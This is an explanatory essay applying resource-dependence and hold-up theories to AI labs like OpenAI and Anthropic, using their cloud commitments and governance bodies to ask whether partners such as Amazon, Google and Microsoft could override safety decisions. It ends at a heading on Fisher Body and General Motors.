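# Resource dependence and hold-up between AI labs and their cloud partners

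## The companies, their governance and the two theories

Resource dependence and hold-up are two explanations of how one company gains power over another that relies on it. Resource dependence comes from the sociology of organizations, and hold-up comes from economics. Both are relevant to AI labs, companies that mainly build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Labs run their models largely in data centers that belong to hyperscalers. Hyperscalers are the few companies that rent out computing power on the largest scale, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They also own shares in the labs and sell the labs' models to their own customers.

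OpenAI put a nonprofit above its business, and Anthropic a trust, so that someone could act when safety and profit conflicted. The legal powers of these bodies and the board, together with the charter and share classes, make up a lab's formal governance. Real authority is effective control over what the lab does, whoever holds the legal right to decide. People with formal power can lack real authority when a partner, a company that supplies a lab with computing power and often with money or customers as well, controls something the lab needs to operate. For example, a board may have the legal right to stop a product launch, but using it could endanger the lab's access to chips. How can a trustee, a regulator or a journalist tell whether a particular lab is this dependent on a partner?

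### What a lab buys, and why one partner often sells it everything

A lab mainly buys compute, the use of specialized chips over time, to train new models and serve finished ones to users. According to its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About four fifths of that money therefore went into models that had yet to earn anything.

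That split matters to a board that is thinking of slowing down. Spending on users falls when they leave, but spending on research capacity does not if the lab has already promised to pay for it. Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, $389.9 billion of it to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Much of this is take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its own customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and at that rate $475 billion is about seven years of sales. Broader counts of the commitments range from $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) to roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz (2026). The gap probably depends on which chip leases are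 included.

Bills of this size fall due before the revenue meant to cover them, so a lab also needs capital. It needs distribution too, meaning a way to reach business customers, many of whom already buy computing from a hyperscaler and can add a lab's model to the same account. A hyperscaler already has cash, data centers and customers, and it has a reason to offer them together because money it invests in a lab comes back as payment for compute.

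Microsoft's ties to OpenAI are the closest, and began in 2019 with a $1 billion investment. By April 2026, according to the law firm BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), Microsoft held a large stake in OpenAI, received a share of its revenue, and had access to its intellectual property until 2032 and the right to resell its services through the Azure cloud, while OpenAI had committed to very large purchases of cloud services. Amazon's ties to Anthropic are looser. Amazon has invested heavily, is Anthropic's primary cloud and training partner and offers Claude through its Bedrock service, but Anthropic has granted it no comparable rights to intellectual property and also uses chips from Google and Nvidia.

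Sometimes capital and compute are hard to tell apart. The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of loan, from Anthropic, which can use them only to pay rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports these terms from contracts filed with the prospectus, which also give Google a right to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A clause like Google's affects governance without anyone intending it to, because if the board holds back a product, revenue falls, and Google may then withhold money for chips.

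### Who governs OpenAI and Anthropic

Both labs are now public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. The labs differ in who has authority over the directors.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. When its research needed more money, it set up for-profit subsidiaries that could sell shares to investors and employees, and left the nonprofit's board in control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the directors owed their duties to the charitable purpose and that investors, including Microsoft, accepted a cap on profits of up to a hundred times their investment. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the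 OpenAI Foundation, owns shares in it and can appoint and remove its directors. The chapter, written before the change, predicted that the new structure would give the company wide latitude in weighing mission against profit. Delaware's attorney general narrowed that latitude by obtaining a commitment that directors consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

At Anthropic the corresponding body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. They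 now elect four of seven, and the company's seven founders, who together control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, can elect the other three. For one of the trustees' four seats, a committee of the board can reject their choice and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's partners have much less say in such votes, because the company created a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Any power those partners have over Anthropic must therefore come mostly from what they supply.

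These structures exist for the sake of a few decisions that commercial interest would resist:

- dismissing a chief executive in whom investors and partners have placed their confidence;
- delaying the training of a model while competitors carry on and the bills for reserved capacity keep arriving;
- refusing to release a model that would sell;
- refusing a customer, perhaps one that a partner brought in.

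The foundation and the trust can affect the last three only indirectly. They choose directors, the directors choose and instruct the executives, and the executives delay or refuse. The law doesn't compel any of them to act. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the deployment of an AI system as an example of a decision in which directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' finances, but adds that this permission alone does not make them accountable to the public. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose, and courts defer to directors on how to balance these interests. Anthropic's legal advisers have written that the company and certain groups of long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might well sue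 a trustee who harms the company, but are unlikely to sue one who allows an unsafe but profitable strategy. The outcome therefore depends on whether the people in these positions are willing and able to use their powers.

The same chapter doubts that they are. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders, while the greater pressure comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also have a large interest in the company's profits. Its main evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days under pressure from the staff and its supplier Microsoft. But the staff and Microsoft pushed in the same direction, so the outcome alone does not show how much a supplier could achieve without the staff. Separating their influence requires an account of where a supplier's power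 comes from.

### Power from need and power from sunk investment

Calling a company powerful means little without saying whom it has power over. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, made this the starting point of what became resource dependence theory. One party depends on another more the more it wants something the other controls, and less the more easily it can get that thing elsewhere, allowing for the expense and trouble of switching. The second party's power over the first is equal to that dependence. Each usually needs something from the other, so power runs both ways. A hyperscaler that has built data centers for a lab, or that sells the lab's models, also depends on the lab.

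Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when the stronger party demands something the weaker one would rather not give, so years of harmony between a lab and its partner are poor evidence that the partner is weak. The demand also need not concern the thing that created the dependence. A partner that supplies a lab's chips, for example, could gain influence over a release date. The weaker party may also change its own values until it no longer minds meeting the demand, which Emerson called cost reduction. A lab's board might come to regard fast releases as part of its mission, and its partner would then never have to overrule it to get them.

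*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) developed this idea into a theory of how outside constraints shape whole organizations. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, the factors that determine dependence include how important a resource is, how few parties control it and how much discretion they have over who gets it. Compute is plainly important to a lab, but how much discretion a hyperscaler has depends on the contract. A hyperscaler that must deliver a fixed number of chips on a fixed date has less discretion than one that can allocate scarce chips as it likes.

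Hold-up begins later, after the parties have signed a contract and invested. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains it with the example of a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. Before buying the press, the owner could have refused any rent below $5,500. Afterwards, the $4,000 is sunk. The first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the rent almost to $3,500, and the owner will still earn more by accepting than by leasing to the second. If there were no second publisher, the first could take up to $3,000 a day from the owner instead of $2,000.

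That $3,000 is the quasi-rent, the value of an asset in its present use minus its value in the next best use. The press is a relationship-specific investment, meaning spending that is worth much less if the relationship ends. Hold-up is the demand for better terms after such an investment has been made. The press owner can also hold up the newspaper, which has to appear every morning, by inventing a breakdown and asking for more than $5,500. A sound contract is only a partial defense, because the threat of delay while a court hears the case still gives some bargaining power. Klein and colleagues credit the economist Oliver Williamson with much of the groundwork, including the idea that a party with many possible partners before signing may have very few afterwards.

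A lab can similarly tie itself to one company's chips. Training software, compilers and model design all have to fit the hardware, and BCLP argues that once a lab has tuned them to one company's chips, switching takes a great deal of engineering and may reduce performance. Renegotiating the contract cannot undo that dependence. However, BCLP doesn't estimate the cost of switching, so its argument shows that a quasi-rent exists but not how large it is.

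The two theories differ on what creates the power. Suppose that chips are scarce and only three companies have any to rent, but that a lab's software runs equally well on all of them. Emerson would call the lab highly dependent. Klein and colleagues would see a possible monopoly rent, the gain that sellers make when rivals cannot enter the market, but no quasi-rent, because the lab has made no investment tied to any one seller. Now suppose that capacity is plentiful and a dozen clouds compete for customers, but the lab's software runs well on the chips of only one. The lab then faces a serious danger of hold-up even in a fully competitive market, because its own engineers made its software dependent on one seller's chips. Emerson's measure would also show dependence in this case, since it includes the cost of alternatives, but it would not distinguish the case from scarcity. The distinction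 matters because new suppliers relieve a shortage but do little for a lab that cannot move its work to them.

The two theories also differ over what a partner can get. In hold-up, a partner can extract money, but only up to the quasi-rent at risk, because beyond that the other side does better to leave. Emerson set no such limit and did not confine power to price, which makes his theory more alarming for a trustee and harder to test. Neither theory establishes that a hyperscaler wants to interfere in a lab's safety decisions, since it might use all its leverage to get better prices.

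### The steps of an assessment

Someone who has to judge whether a lab's board or trust still binds can put the two theories to work in order:

1. Measure the dependence in both directions: how much the lab needs each partner, how much each partner needs the lab, and how quickly either could replace the other.
2. Estimate in money what a partner could gain by reopening the deal. This turns on each side's outside option, what it would get if the relationship ended.
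3. Read the contracts for residual control rights, the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Outsiders will meet gaps here; Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, Rijo notes, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding.
4. Predict from this which decisions the board could still carry out, and against which partner, before looking at what happened.
5. Test the predictions, first on older industries where the outcome is known, then on OpenAI and Microsoft, on Anthropic, and on labs that larger companies have absorbed.
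6. Choose safeguards, and estimate how long the lab could keep refusing if a partner withheld compute or money in return.

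## Measuring which side depends more

Emerson equated one party's power with the other's dependence, so an assessor has two dependences to measure in every relationship. A company is more dependent the more it values what the other controls and the worse its alternatives are. Emerson left it to researchers to find out how these two factors combine, and he thought there was no single proper way to measure them. An assessor therefore can't calculate a lab's dependence with a standard formula, but can often tell whether it is rising or falling. If engineers make a lab's training software run on a second company's chips, the lab depends less on its old supplier, even if it pays that supplier as much as before. If the lab launches a product that needs twice the computing power, its dependence rises even if its contracts stay the same.

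Pfeffer and Salancik's three tests are easier to apply to a company's accounts. One of them, importance, has two parts: how large a share of the company's purchases or sales the exchange makes up, and whether the company could keep operating without it. Electricity is a small expense for most offices, but few could work without it. Compute matters to Anthropic in both ways. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that it spent about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. The bill has shrunk relative to revenue, but Anthropic still cannot run Claude without chips.

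The other two tests are how much discretion the supplier has, which its contracts with the lab limit, and how concentrated supply is, which should count only suppliers the buyer can use in practice. Pfeffer and Salancik treated dependence as the product of importance and concentration, so in their view a vital input that many companies sell creates little dependence, as does a trivial input with only one seller.

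### Imbalance and mutual dependence

The difference between the two sides' dependences is the power imbalance, and their sum is the mutual dependence. Suppose a lab's dependence on its partner is 8 on a scale of 10. If the partner's dependence on the lab is 2, the imbalance is 6 and the mutual dependence is 10. If the partner's dependence is also 8, the imbalance is 0 and the mutual dependence is 16. The lab needs its partner equally in both cases, but its bargaining position is much better in the second because the partner needs it too.

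Emerson had already defined imbalance and mutual dependence, under the names "power advantage" and "cohesion". Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, revived the distinction because they thought resource dependence theory had become "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research". They tested it on mergers. A company that depends on another for a resource can try to gain control of that resource by buying or merging with the other company. If dependence in general caused mergers, imbalance and mutual dependence should both make them more common.

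Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers and acquisitions between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. They found that mutual dependence was a key driver of these deals, because both companies have something to gain when each needs the other badly. Power imbalance was an obstacle, because the stronger company does well out of the existing arrangement and has little reason to agree to the merger that the weaker one wants.

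Imbalance indicates which side could better withstand a dispute, and mutual dependence indicates how much the two would lose in total. A partner that hardly needs the lab can credibly threaten to withhold chips, but one that needs the lab as much as the lab needs it would also hurt itself, so the lab's board has a better chance of defying the threat successfully. High mutual dependence can still constrain the board. Emerson suggested that two parties in that position might be "controlled by the relation itself". A board that wanted to delay a model would face resistance from its own executives as well as from the partner, since both would have a great deal to lose. Casciaro and Piskorski's results suggest that such a pair is also more likely to merge, which could end the board's independence.

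Some evidence suggests that companies do not always gain from having power over their partners. Gulati and Sytch (2007) surveyed the purchasing relationships of two large American carmakers. The carmakers did better where they and a supplier depended heavily on each other, partly because the two worked together more and exchanged better information. A carmaker's results were worse where it had the advantage over its supplier, but a supplier's advantage had no effect on them. Piskorski and Casciaro found something similar in the profit rates of American industries from 1977 to 1992. Once mutual dependence is high enough, the stronger side takes a larger share of a much smaller gain, and can end up worse off than if the two sides were equal. A hyperscaler that understood this might choose not to push a lab for the best terms it could get. Both results concern business performance, however,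 and a hyperscaler that offers generous prices could still press for an earlier release.

### One partner for everything, or three for one thing each

To compare partners, an assessor can draw up a table with one row each for compute, capital and distribution. Each row gives the share that comes from the largest partner (a measure of concentration), the time the lab would take to replace that partner (a measure of its alternatives), and how much the partner relies on the lab in return. The assessor should then look for a company that appears in more than one row.

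Relying on one company for compute, distribution and capital is dangerous because a lab with separate suppliers can partly replace one resource with another. A lab with cash can rent chips elsewhere, and a lab with strong sales can manage for a while without investors. Suppose a lab needs twelve months to replace its compute, nine to replace its distribution and six to replace its capital. If a different partner supplies each and the compute supplier withdraws, the lab can use its investor's money to pay a new supplier, and its distributor can keep selling whatever models the lab still has the capacity to run. If one partner supplied all three and withdrew, the lab would have to search for chips while its funding and sales were both falling, so replacing its compute would probably take longer than twelve months. The partner could also choose the mildest threat that would work. It might respond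 to a delayed model by slowing an investment while leaving the lab's access to chips unchanged.

If all three resources are critical, however, any one of the three partners could halt the lab, and the board has more demands to worry about. But each partner has less leverage, and the other two have reasons to keep the lab running, because one has invested in it and the other sells its models. This protection works only while the partners want different things. All three profit from growth, so all three could want a faster release, and then having several partners would help the board very little.

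### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 commits it to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. Sean adds these minimums up to $276.2 billion. Google's share is 43.9%, Amazon's 39.8% and Microsoft's 16.3%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's share and adds up the results. It equals 1 for a single supplier and 0.33 for three equal ones. For Anthropic's three minimums it is

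0.439² + 0.398² + 0.163² ≈ 0.38

which is about what 2.6 suppliers of equal size would give. The contracts run for different periods, but using Sean's yearly averages instead of the totals barely changes the index, although Google's share rises to 48%.

Including SpaceXAI makes more difference. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with it by 2029, Zinner reports, under contracts that either side can cancel at short notice from early 2027. Payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is more than the yearly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. With SpaceXAI included, the index for yearly spending is 0.36, almost the same as before, but SpaceXAI becomes the largest supplier, with about half of the total. Its real share will be lower if Anthropic spends more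 than the minimum with the others. The index also leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for capacity on Google's chips from 2028 to 2031, some of it to Google itself.

No filing gives the time a lab would need to replace a supplier, but contract dates allow a rough estimate. Anthropic signed its agreement with Microsoft in November 2025, and the spending period began a year later. The extra capacity on Google's chips will not start to arrive until 2028. One to two years is therefore a reasonable guess for replacing a large compute supplier, or less if another supplier has spare capacity.

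Capital is easier to replace. A partner cannot take back money it has already invested, so its leverage comes mostly from what it has promised but not yet paid. According to Zinner, Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more and Amazon for up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Rijo gives $30 billion for Google. On either figure, Broadcom's $42 billion in notes for chip rent is about half of the financing that the three companies have promised. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and in its last preliminary prospectus it offered about 801 million new shares at $70 or more, which is at least $56 billion. It had also found other investors quickly. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $13 billion round in September 2025 and a $30 billion round five months later, both led by investment firms, although Microsoft and Nvidia supplied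 some of the second.

Developers can reach Claude directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the research firm Sacra. The most important figure for distribution, how much of Anthropic's revenue comes through each cloud, is not public. A customer who loses access to Claude on one cloud can get it on another, but may have to go through a new purchasing and security review first.

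*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) measures how much the partners rely on Anthropic by dividing the yearly value of each supply contract by the supplier's revenue. The share is 4.1% for Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon, but 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. Losing Anthropic's business would therefore hurt SpaceX's sales far more than those of the big clouds. Amazon has more at stake than its share of revenue, though. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19% of the orders that Amazon's cloud business has yet to fill, by Sean's calculation, and Amazon values its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. An investment of that size gives Amazon a strong reason not to ruin Anthropic, but also to dislike a decision that would lower Anthropic's share price.

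OpenAI publishes no comparable filing, so most of its figures come from its suppliers or from outside trackers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It also lists $248 billion in contracts between Amazon and the two labs combined, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI. The resulting index is about 0.32, slightly lower than Anthropic's but based on much less certain figures.

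Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is better documented than the reverse. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, including OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. Its total revenue that year was $331.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026), so OpenAI accounted for about 7%. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026), citing the company's quarterly filing, reports that OpenAI brought in about $10 billion, or 11% of revenue, in the following quarter. OpenAI accounts for a larger share of future sales. Microsoft had $627 billion in unfilled commercial orders in March 2026, and OpenAI's $250 billion commitment would make up as much as 40% of that, depending on how much OpenAI had already used.

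Microsoft still owns about a quarter of OpenAI, but by June 2026 it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it promised, so it had only $1.1 billion left to withhold. The table below collects these figures. Its replacement times are estimates.

| Lab and resource | Largest partner's share | Time to replace it | Partner's reliance in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compute | Google, 44% of the three clouds' minimums; SpaceXAI, about half of yearly commitments at full delivery | One to two years | 4% of Alphabet's revenue; 63% of SpaceX's |
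| Anthropic, capital | Broadcom, about half of the financing promised by partners | Months | 39% of Broadcom's revenue |
| Anthropic, distribution | Unpublished; Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude | Weeks to months | Unpublished |
| OpenAI, compute | Oracle, about 41% of signed contracts; Microsoft, 34% | One to two years | 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter |
| OpenAI, capital | Microsoft, with $1.1 billion still to pay | Months | A stake of about 25% |
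| OpenAI, distribution | Unpublished; Microsoft resells OpenAI's services | Unknown | Revenue-sharing payments, amount unpublished |

No company ranks first in every row for either lab. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with some compute, capital and distribution, so a serious dispute with any of them would affect all three at once, though the other two companies could fill part of each gap. Anthropic's relationship with Google is the most lopsided, since Anthropic would need a year or more to replace Google, while Alphabet earns only about 4% of its revenue from the contract. Anthropic and SpaceXAI depend on each other much more, and the imbalance between them is smaller. OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft has also become more balanced since 2023, when Microsoft was its only large cloud supplier. OpenAI now has more alternatives, and Microsoft earns more from it.

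### How to misread the numbers

The choice of denominator can change a measure of dependence more than any fact about the lab. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. The newest and largest total, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), comes from the amended prospectus of 10 November.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
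|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| $389.9 billion | Commitments to those three and SpaceXAI | Kahn |
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases from the main partners, including the smaller suppliers Nscale and Lambda | Kahn |
| $671.5 billion | Signed contracts at face value, including upper limits | AIStockWire |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
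| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations up to 2045, most of them for compute | EconoTimes |

Google's minimum is 44% of the smallest total and 13% of the largest. The $389.9 billion figure needs particular care because it combines money that Anthropic must pay with money that it may never pay. It equals the three minimums in the October prospectus, when Google's was still $114.5 billion, plus the full $120.5 billion that Anthropic might spend with SpaceXAI. An assessor should divide minimums by minimums, or one year's spending by one year's spending, and use the same measure at each date.

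Contracts also include capacity that has not yet been delivered. The clouds earn Anthropic's money only as they build and deliver that capacity, and in October Microsoft told investors that some of the processors it rents from other companies were arriving late. Anthropic's obligations for the twelve months after September 2026 are $70.7 billion, while its third-quarter compute bill is equivalent to about $39 billion a year. The two figures do not cover quite the same things, but the gap suggests that much of the capacity Anthropic was counting on had not yet arrived. A lab may depend on different companies for its present operations and for its next model, so an assessor ideally needs one table of who runs the lab's machines today and another of who has promised it future machines. Anthropic's published compute bill is not broken down by supplier, so outsiders can only use contracts as a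 rough substitute for the first table.

Finally, revenue is a poor measure of what a partner would lose. Microsoft's operating profit was about 47% of its revenue in fiscal 2026. If it earned the same margin on its $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, OpenAI would account for 7% of its operating profit. At a margin of 10%, the share would be under 2%. Renting out computers is expensive, whereas revenue-sharing payments cost Microsoft almost nothing to collect, so the margin depends on how much of the revenue comes from each, which Microsoft doesn't disclose.

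The same caution applies to the estimate in Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* that OpenAI provides about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales. According to 金融界's *微软披露，OpenAI贡献微软七成AI收入，达241亿美元* (2026), the calculation divides $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI by roughly $34 billion in total AI sales, which is itself an estimate based on earlier growth. As Newsquawk notes, Microsoft has financed part of this revenue through its own investment in OpenAI, but the $11.9 billion it has paid in over the whole partnership is less than half of what it received from OpenAI in that one year.

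## Estimating what a partner could gain by reopening the deal

After identifying which partners a lab depends on, an assessor has to work out how much one of them could gain by demanding new terms. In hold-up theory, that gain depends on what each side would lose if the relationship ended, which the assessor can at least try to estimate.

### How competition disappears after signing

Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, described how a competitive deal turns into a dependent one. Several suppliers compete for a contract, which gets the buyer a good price. The buyer and the winner then spend money on equipment and training that are useful only for dealing with each other. The losing bidders are now no longer a real alternative, because the buyer would have to repeat that spending to switch to one of them. The supplier would also struggle to find another buyer. Williamson called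 this a bilateral monopoly, a market with one buyer and one seller.

Dependence does harm mainly because the contract can't settle everything in advance. Nobody can foresee everything that will happen over ten years, so the two sides have to keep renegotiating. Williamson argued that each time, both want the change that raises their joint profit, but each also wants as much of the gain as it can get. They haggle over useful changes, or keep quiet about them for fear of what the other side will ask. They could add a clause promising to behave responsibly whenever something unexpected comes up, but no court could enforce anything so general, so it would work only if both sides kept their word.

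AI labs have to renegotiate often because their needs grow so fast. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has committed to buy. Anthropic will have to get much of that extra compute from companies it already relies on.

### What ties a lab to its partner

The amount at risk in these negotiations is the part of the quasi-rent that no rival offer protects. In Klein and colleagues' printing-press example, this was $2,000 of a $3,000 daily quasi-rent. An assessor should therefore compare a lab's present deal with the best other offer it could actually get, not with having no compute at all.

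Williamson sorted relationship-specific investments by what makes them hard to use elsewhere. Four of his kinds matter most for labs.

| Kind | Example from a lab and its partner | Who loses if they part |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The partner builds a data center beside the lab's existing one so that a single training run can use both | Mostly the partner |
| Equipment | The partner builds servers to the lab's design, and the lab fits its software to the partner's chips | Both |
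| Staff knowledge | The lab's engineers learn how one cloud's machines fail and how to keep a training run going | Mostly the lab |
| Dedicated capacity | The partner buys ordinary machines, but far more than its other customers would rent | The partner |

Staff knowledge is easy to underestimate. Williamson cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a Hungarian factory fail for a year to make one flawless light bulb with a new machine, although an identical machine was working well in Germany. A lab that moved to unfamiliar chips could have the same trouble, so replacing a large supplier may take longer than the one to two years that contract dates suggest.

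Williamson later added timing to his list. A lab loses far more from an interruption halfway through a training run, or a week before a launch, than at a quieter time, and a partner can choose when to make its demand. BCLP argues that training ties a lab to particular chips more tightly than serving customers does. A partner may therefore have more power over a lab's next model than over the one it already sells.

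### A worked example

Suppose compute is worth 100 a year to a lab and costs the partner 40 to run. Before the lab signs, rival suppliers would charge 45, so the lab agrees to pay the partner 45 and keeps 55. The 5 the partner earns above its running costs goes toward the cost of building the data center.

Later, chips become scarcer and the market price rises to 50. The partner could now rent the same capacity to someone else and keep 10 after running costs. The lab could also buy elsewhere at 50, but rewriting its software and losing sales during the move would cost the equivalent of 35 a year. That would leave the lab with 100 − 50 − 35 = 15.

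If the two stay together, they have 100 − 40 = 60 a year to divide. If they part, they have 15 + 10 = 25 between them. Staying together is therefore worth 35, exactly the moving cost that they avoid. Theoretical models often assume that the side demanding new terms gets half of what is at stake, as Klein (2009) notes in *Asset specificity and holdups*. On an equal split each side receives its outside option plus 17.5, which gives the lab 32.5 and the partner 27.5. The new price is 67.5, half as much again as the lab agreed to pay. In general,

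price = ½ × (100 + 40 − lab's outside option + partner's outside option)

| Situation | Lab's outside option | Partner's outside option | Gain from staying together | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab would have to move, partner can re-let | 15 | 10 | 35 | 67.5 |
| Lab already uses a second supplier | 50 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Lab would have to move, partner cannot re-let | 15 | 0 | 45 | 62.5 |
| Lab already uses a second supplier, partner cannot re-let | 50 | 0 | 10 | 45 |

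Only part of the increase from 45 to 67.5 is hold-up. The market price has risen by 5, and the partner could get that increase from any customer. The other 17.5 comes from the lab's difficulty in moving to another supplier. If the lab already uses a second supplier, the partner can't extract any of this 17.5, because the lab has already paid to adapt its software. The lab should be willing to spend up to 17.5 a year to keep that supplier available, even if it never needs the extra machines. Klein and colleagues counted such standby arrangements among the costs of hold-up, since they use up real resources only to improve one side's bargaining position.

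The two sides may not split the gain equally. The partner would accept any price above 50, and the lab would pay up to 85; beyond that, it would do better to leave. The side that can wait longer will probably get more, so a lab with an urgent launch might pay close to 85. An assessor should report the whole range and treat the midpoint as a convention.

Outsiders rarely know any of these numbers for a real lab, but they can work backwards from a demand the partner might make. A 10% price increase on Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google would cost about $12 billion by 2033. If Google could rent the capacity to someone else at the market price and the two companies split the gain equally, Google could get that increase only if moving the work would cost Anthropic about $24 billion. An engineer who knew Anthropic's software could judge whether that figure is plausible.

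Growing profits also give a partner a reason to demand more. Klein and colleagues pointed out that the owner of the printing press might ask for more after noticing that the publisher was doing better. Anthropic's compute bill has fallen sharply relative to its revenue since early 2025, so its suppliers now have much more to bargain over.

### Partners can lose too

A data center built for one lab is a specific investment, and the lab can exploit it. In the example, suppose the market price had stayed at 45, the lab could move without cost, and nobody else wanted the partner's capacity. The lab's outside option would be 55 and the partner's zero, so the formula would give a price of 42.5. The partner would recover only half of the 5 a year it was counting on to pay for the building.

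Take-or-pay contracts protect partners against this, because a lab that owes the money anyway gains nothing by threatening to leave. But they also weaken the lab's position. If it moved to another supplier while still owing its old one 45 a year, its outside option would fall from 15 to a loss of 30. The lab could presumably stop paying if the partner failed to deliver what the contract promised, but it would have no such remedy if the partner met the contract and was unhelpful about everything else.

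Which side is more exposed to hold-up depends heavily on the market for chips. In a shortage, a cloud partner can quickly rent a data center to another customer, even if it was built for a particular lab. In a glut it cannot, and a lab without minimum commitments could ask for a large discount. SpaceXAI could face such a demand from early 2027, when Anthropic can cancel its contracts with SpaceXAI at short notice.

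Anthropic's other large contracts put it in a weaker position if demand falls, because its customers could cut their spending while its minimum payments continued. It might then have to ask its partners for relief and let them set the conditions. According to Kahn, Anthropic has tried to reduce this risk by offering business customers lower prices in return for multi-year minimum spending commitments that they cannot cancel.

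### When the contract fixes the price

An enforceable price of 45 would stop the partner from charging 67.5, but the lab would still lose 40 a year by leaving, since it would keep 15 instead of 55. The partner can use that potential loss as leverage wherever it holds residual control rights. It might decide who gets new chips first during a shortage, or when to make its next investment. The lab might also need its consent to change legal structure, as in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. In return, the partner could ask for a faster release or the reinstatement of a dismissed executive.

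Suppose the price is fixed at 45, but the contract leaves open who gets new chips first. The lab's board wants to delay a model for safety reasons and would give up as much as 20 to do so. The partner signals that it will serve faster-growing customers first. Getting chips later would cost the lab 30, so the board drops the delay, and the price in the accounts stays at 45. If a second supplier could fill most of the gap, getting chips later might cost the lab only 10, and the board could go ahead with the delay.

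A partner can carry out such threats without losing much revenue. If it moves a lab down the queue during a shortage, it can sell the same chips to someone else, whereas cutting the lab off altogether would lose it a large customer.

A partner might still prefer more money to a say over a release date, depending on what it owns. A 1% fall in the value of Amazon's $238.7 billion stake in Anthropic would cost Amazon about $2.4 billion. Amazon would need about two years to earn that much from a 10% increase in the price of Anthropic's minimum purchases. An investor with a stake this large has more reason to care about decisions that affect the lab's value than about the price of compute.

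### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

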